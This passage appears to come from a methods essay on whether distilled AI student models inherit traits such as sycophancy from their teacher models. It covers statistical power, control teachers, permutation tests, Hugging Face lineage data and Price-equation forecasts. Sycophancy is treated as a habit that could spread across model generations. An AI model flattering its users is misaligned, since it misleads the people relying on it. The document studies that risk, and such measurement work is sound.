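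Nine teachers are too few to conclude that students don't take after their teachers. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.6. A straight line fitted to the published scores has a slope of −0.02 and a standard error of 0.48, which gives an interval from −1.15 to 1.11. The data are therefore consistent with students copying every difference between teachers in full (a slope of 1), though not with students exaggerating every difference by a fifth (a slope of 1.2). With this much scatter, a study would need about 200 teachers to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

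Much of the scatter comes from differences in the amount of text per teacher. To control costs, Sun and colleagues collected more text from some teachers than from others, and between 111 and 2,044 explanations per teacher passed their quality filter. The number that passed had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the student's score. Adding its logarithm to the regression reduces the residual spread from 14 points to 8 and the standard error from 0.48 to 0.28. Collecting equal amounts of text might have achieved the same without an extra term.

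The slope may also be low here because the teachers saw the correct diagnosis before they wrote their explanations, so a teacher that was bad at diagnosis could still write a useful one. The teachers' own scores measured their ability to diagnose, which they hardly needed when writing the students' training text. This reason doesn't apply to habits such as sycophancy.

### A null comparison

Two students can also differ when their teachers have no relevant difference, and a study should measure how much. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) is a good example to follow, although its networks classify internet traffic and don't write text. Abbasi distilled a small network from each of two teachers that were about equally accurate. One teacher was an ensemble, the average of five networks, and the other was a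 single wider network. Abbasi tested whether each student's judgments of which connections looked unfamiliar matched its own teacher's more closely than the other teacher's.

A student trained without any teacher correlated more closely with the ensemble (0.749) than with the wide network (0.707), probably because averaging five networks gives more typical judgments. A simple comparison of the distilled students would therefore have been misleading, so Abbasi subtracted this baseline difference from the difference measured for each of them. After the subtraction, the ensemble's student showed a shift of 0.007 towards the ensemble, and the wide network's student showed a shift of 0.026 towards the wide network.

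To judge whether such shifts are large, Abbasi measured how much the untaught student seemed to prefer one of the ensemble's five networks over another. The networks have the same design and training data and are equally good, so any preference is noise. Across 540 comparisons, the median preference was 0.006, 95% were below 0.016 and the largest was 0.025. The shift of 0.026 is larger than all of these, while the shift of 0.007 is typical of them, even though its confidence interval excludes zero. Abbasi notes that the shifts and these preferences aren't strictly comparable, because the shifts already have the untaught student's preference removed.

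For language models, the control teachers can serve the same purpose as the five equivalent networks. The two controls in each family differ only in their random seeds, so the gap between their students shows how far apart students can end up by chance. If students of two controls often differ by 6 points in sycophancy, a 7-point gap between students of two trained teachers is weak evidence of inheritance. The proposed study has 25 comparisons between students of controls, but they come from only five pairs of control teachers, so a few more controls would be worth adding.

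As a second check, the experimenter randomly shuffles the teachers' scores within each family, keeping each teacher's students together, and recalculates the slope, repeating this several thousand times. If the real slope is no steeper than many of the shuffled ones, the teachers' scores explain little of the students' scores. This check also depends on the number of teachers. Three scores can be arranged in only six ways, so in a single family of three teachers, even the steepest possible slope would turn up by chance one time in six.

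Abbasi also registered ten hypotheses before seeing any results from the test data, and the data supported two of them. A distillation study would benefit from registering its hypotheses too, because it involves many choices of trait score, prompt and subset.

### Released models as data

Training hundreds of students is expensive, but thousands of trained models are already free to download. Existing behavioural data on released teacher-student pairs usually cover very few teachers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how ten AI agents go about fixing software, including one student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The divergence between their patterns of actions was 0.25, about half the 0.52 between models of different generations in one family. This suggests the student picked up some of its teacher's working habits. However, a slope can't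 be estimated from one pair, and a divergence shows how different two models are but not in which direction. The comparison also left out the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so it doesn't show how much of the resemblance came from distillation.

The largest study of inheritance among released models has the opposite problem, because it covers many models but doesn't measure their behaviour. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Many pages name the model from which a new one was made, and the study used this information to draw family trees. It then compared the descriptive data on each page, including the licence, supported languages and task.

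Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the task in 23%. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. The changes tended to go in the same direction, with licences becoming more permissive and multilingual models having descendants listed only for English. This resembles a mean shift in the Price equation.

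These records can't provide a behavioural slope. A licence is a legal choice by whoever uploaded the model, and the label "text generation" applies equally to sycophantic and candid models. Coding permissive licences as 1 and all others as 0, then regressing children on parents, would measure developers' habits. The parent in these trees is also normally the model whose parameters the developer trained further, which in a distillation study is the student's base model, not its teacher. For example, a model trained from Llama on text generated by Qwen would appear as a child of Llama.

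The family trees could still help researchers choose which models to test. If they ran the same sycophancy test on a sample of parents and children, they could estimate how much of this behaviour models keep from their bases. To estimate the teachers' influence, they would also need to find out which models wrote the training text, which the family links don't record.

### The slope in an experiment and the slope among models in use

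The crossed experiment estimates the experimental slope, which is how much students change when someone changes only the teacher's trait. Even a perfect survey would instead estimate the population slope, which is how much students differ when their teachers happen to differ. That slope also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the difference between teachers, such as a base model shared by teacher and student.

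A Price equation forecast needs the population slope, because the forecast is about the teachers developers actually use. Suppose the experimental slope for sycophancy is 0.2, the population slope is 0.5, and developers' preference for flattering teachers makes Cov(w, z) equal to 5. Selection of teachers then adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points to the next generation's average, not counting the mean shift. Using 0.2 would give 1 point. The equation would still balance, but the missing 1.5 points would be in the error term Cov(w, e), whose value nobody knows in advance.

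The experimental slope estimates the effect of changing only the teachers. If developers retrained all their teachers to be 10 points less sycophantic and changed nothing else, their students should become about 2 points less sycophantic. Someone who relied on the population slope would expect a drop of 5 points.

The population slope can also change when distillation works the same way as before. If the slope is steep because developers mostly distil within their own model families, it may fall once they start using other companies' teachers. A forecast for that situation could use the equation from the crossed experiment, which predicts a student's score for any combination of teacher and base in the study, and average the predictions, weighting each by how common its combination is expected to be.

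The forecaster has to know how many students each teacher has. Suppose two teachers score 20 and 60 for sycophancy, and the population slope is 0.5. If they have equal numbers of students, selection contributes nothing. If the teacher scoring 60 has nine students out of ten, selection adds 8 points to the students' average, and if the other teacher has nine out of ten, it subtracts 8. To forecast what users will encounter, the forecaster should count conversations rather than models, because some students may be used far more than others.

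Such counts are likely to be very uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent–child pairs among fine-tuned models but nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. A few parents therefore account for a large share of all descendants. If distillation is similar, an error in one popular teacher's score could change the forecast more than errors in the scores of hundreds of other teachers.
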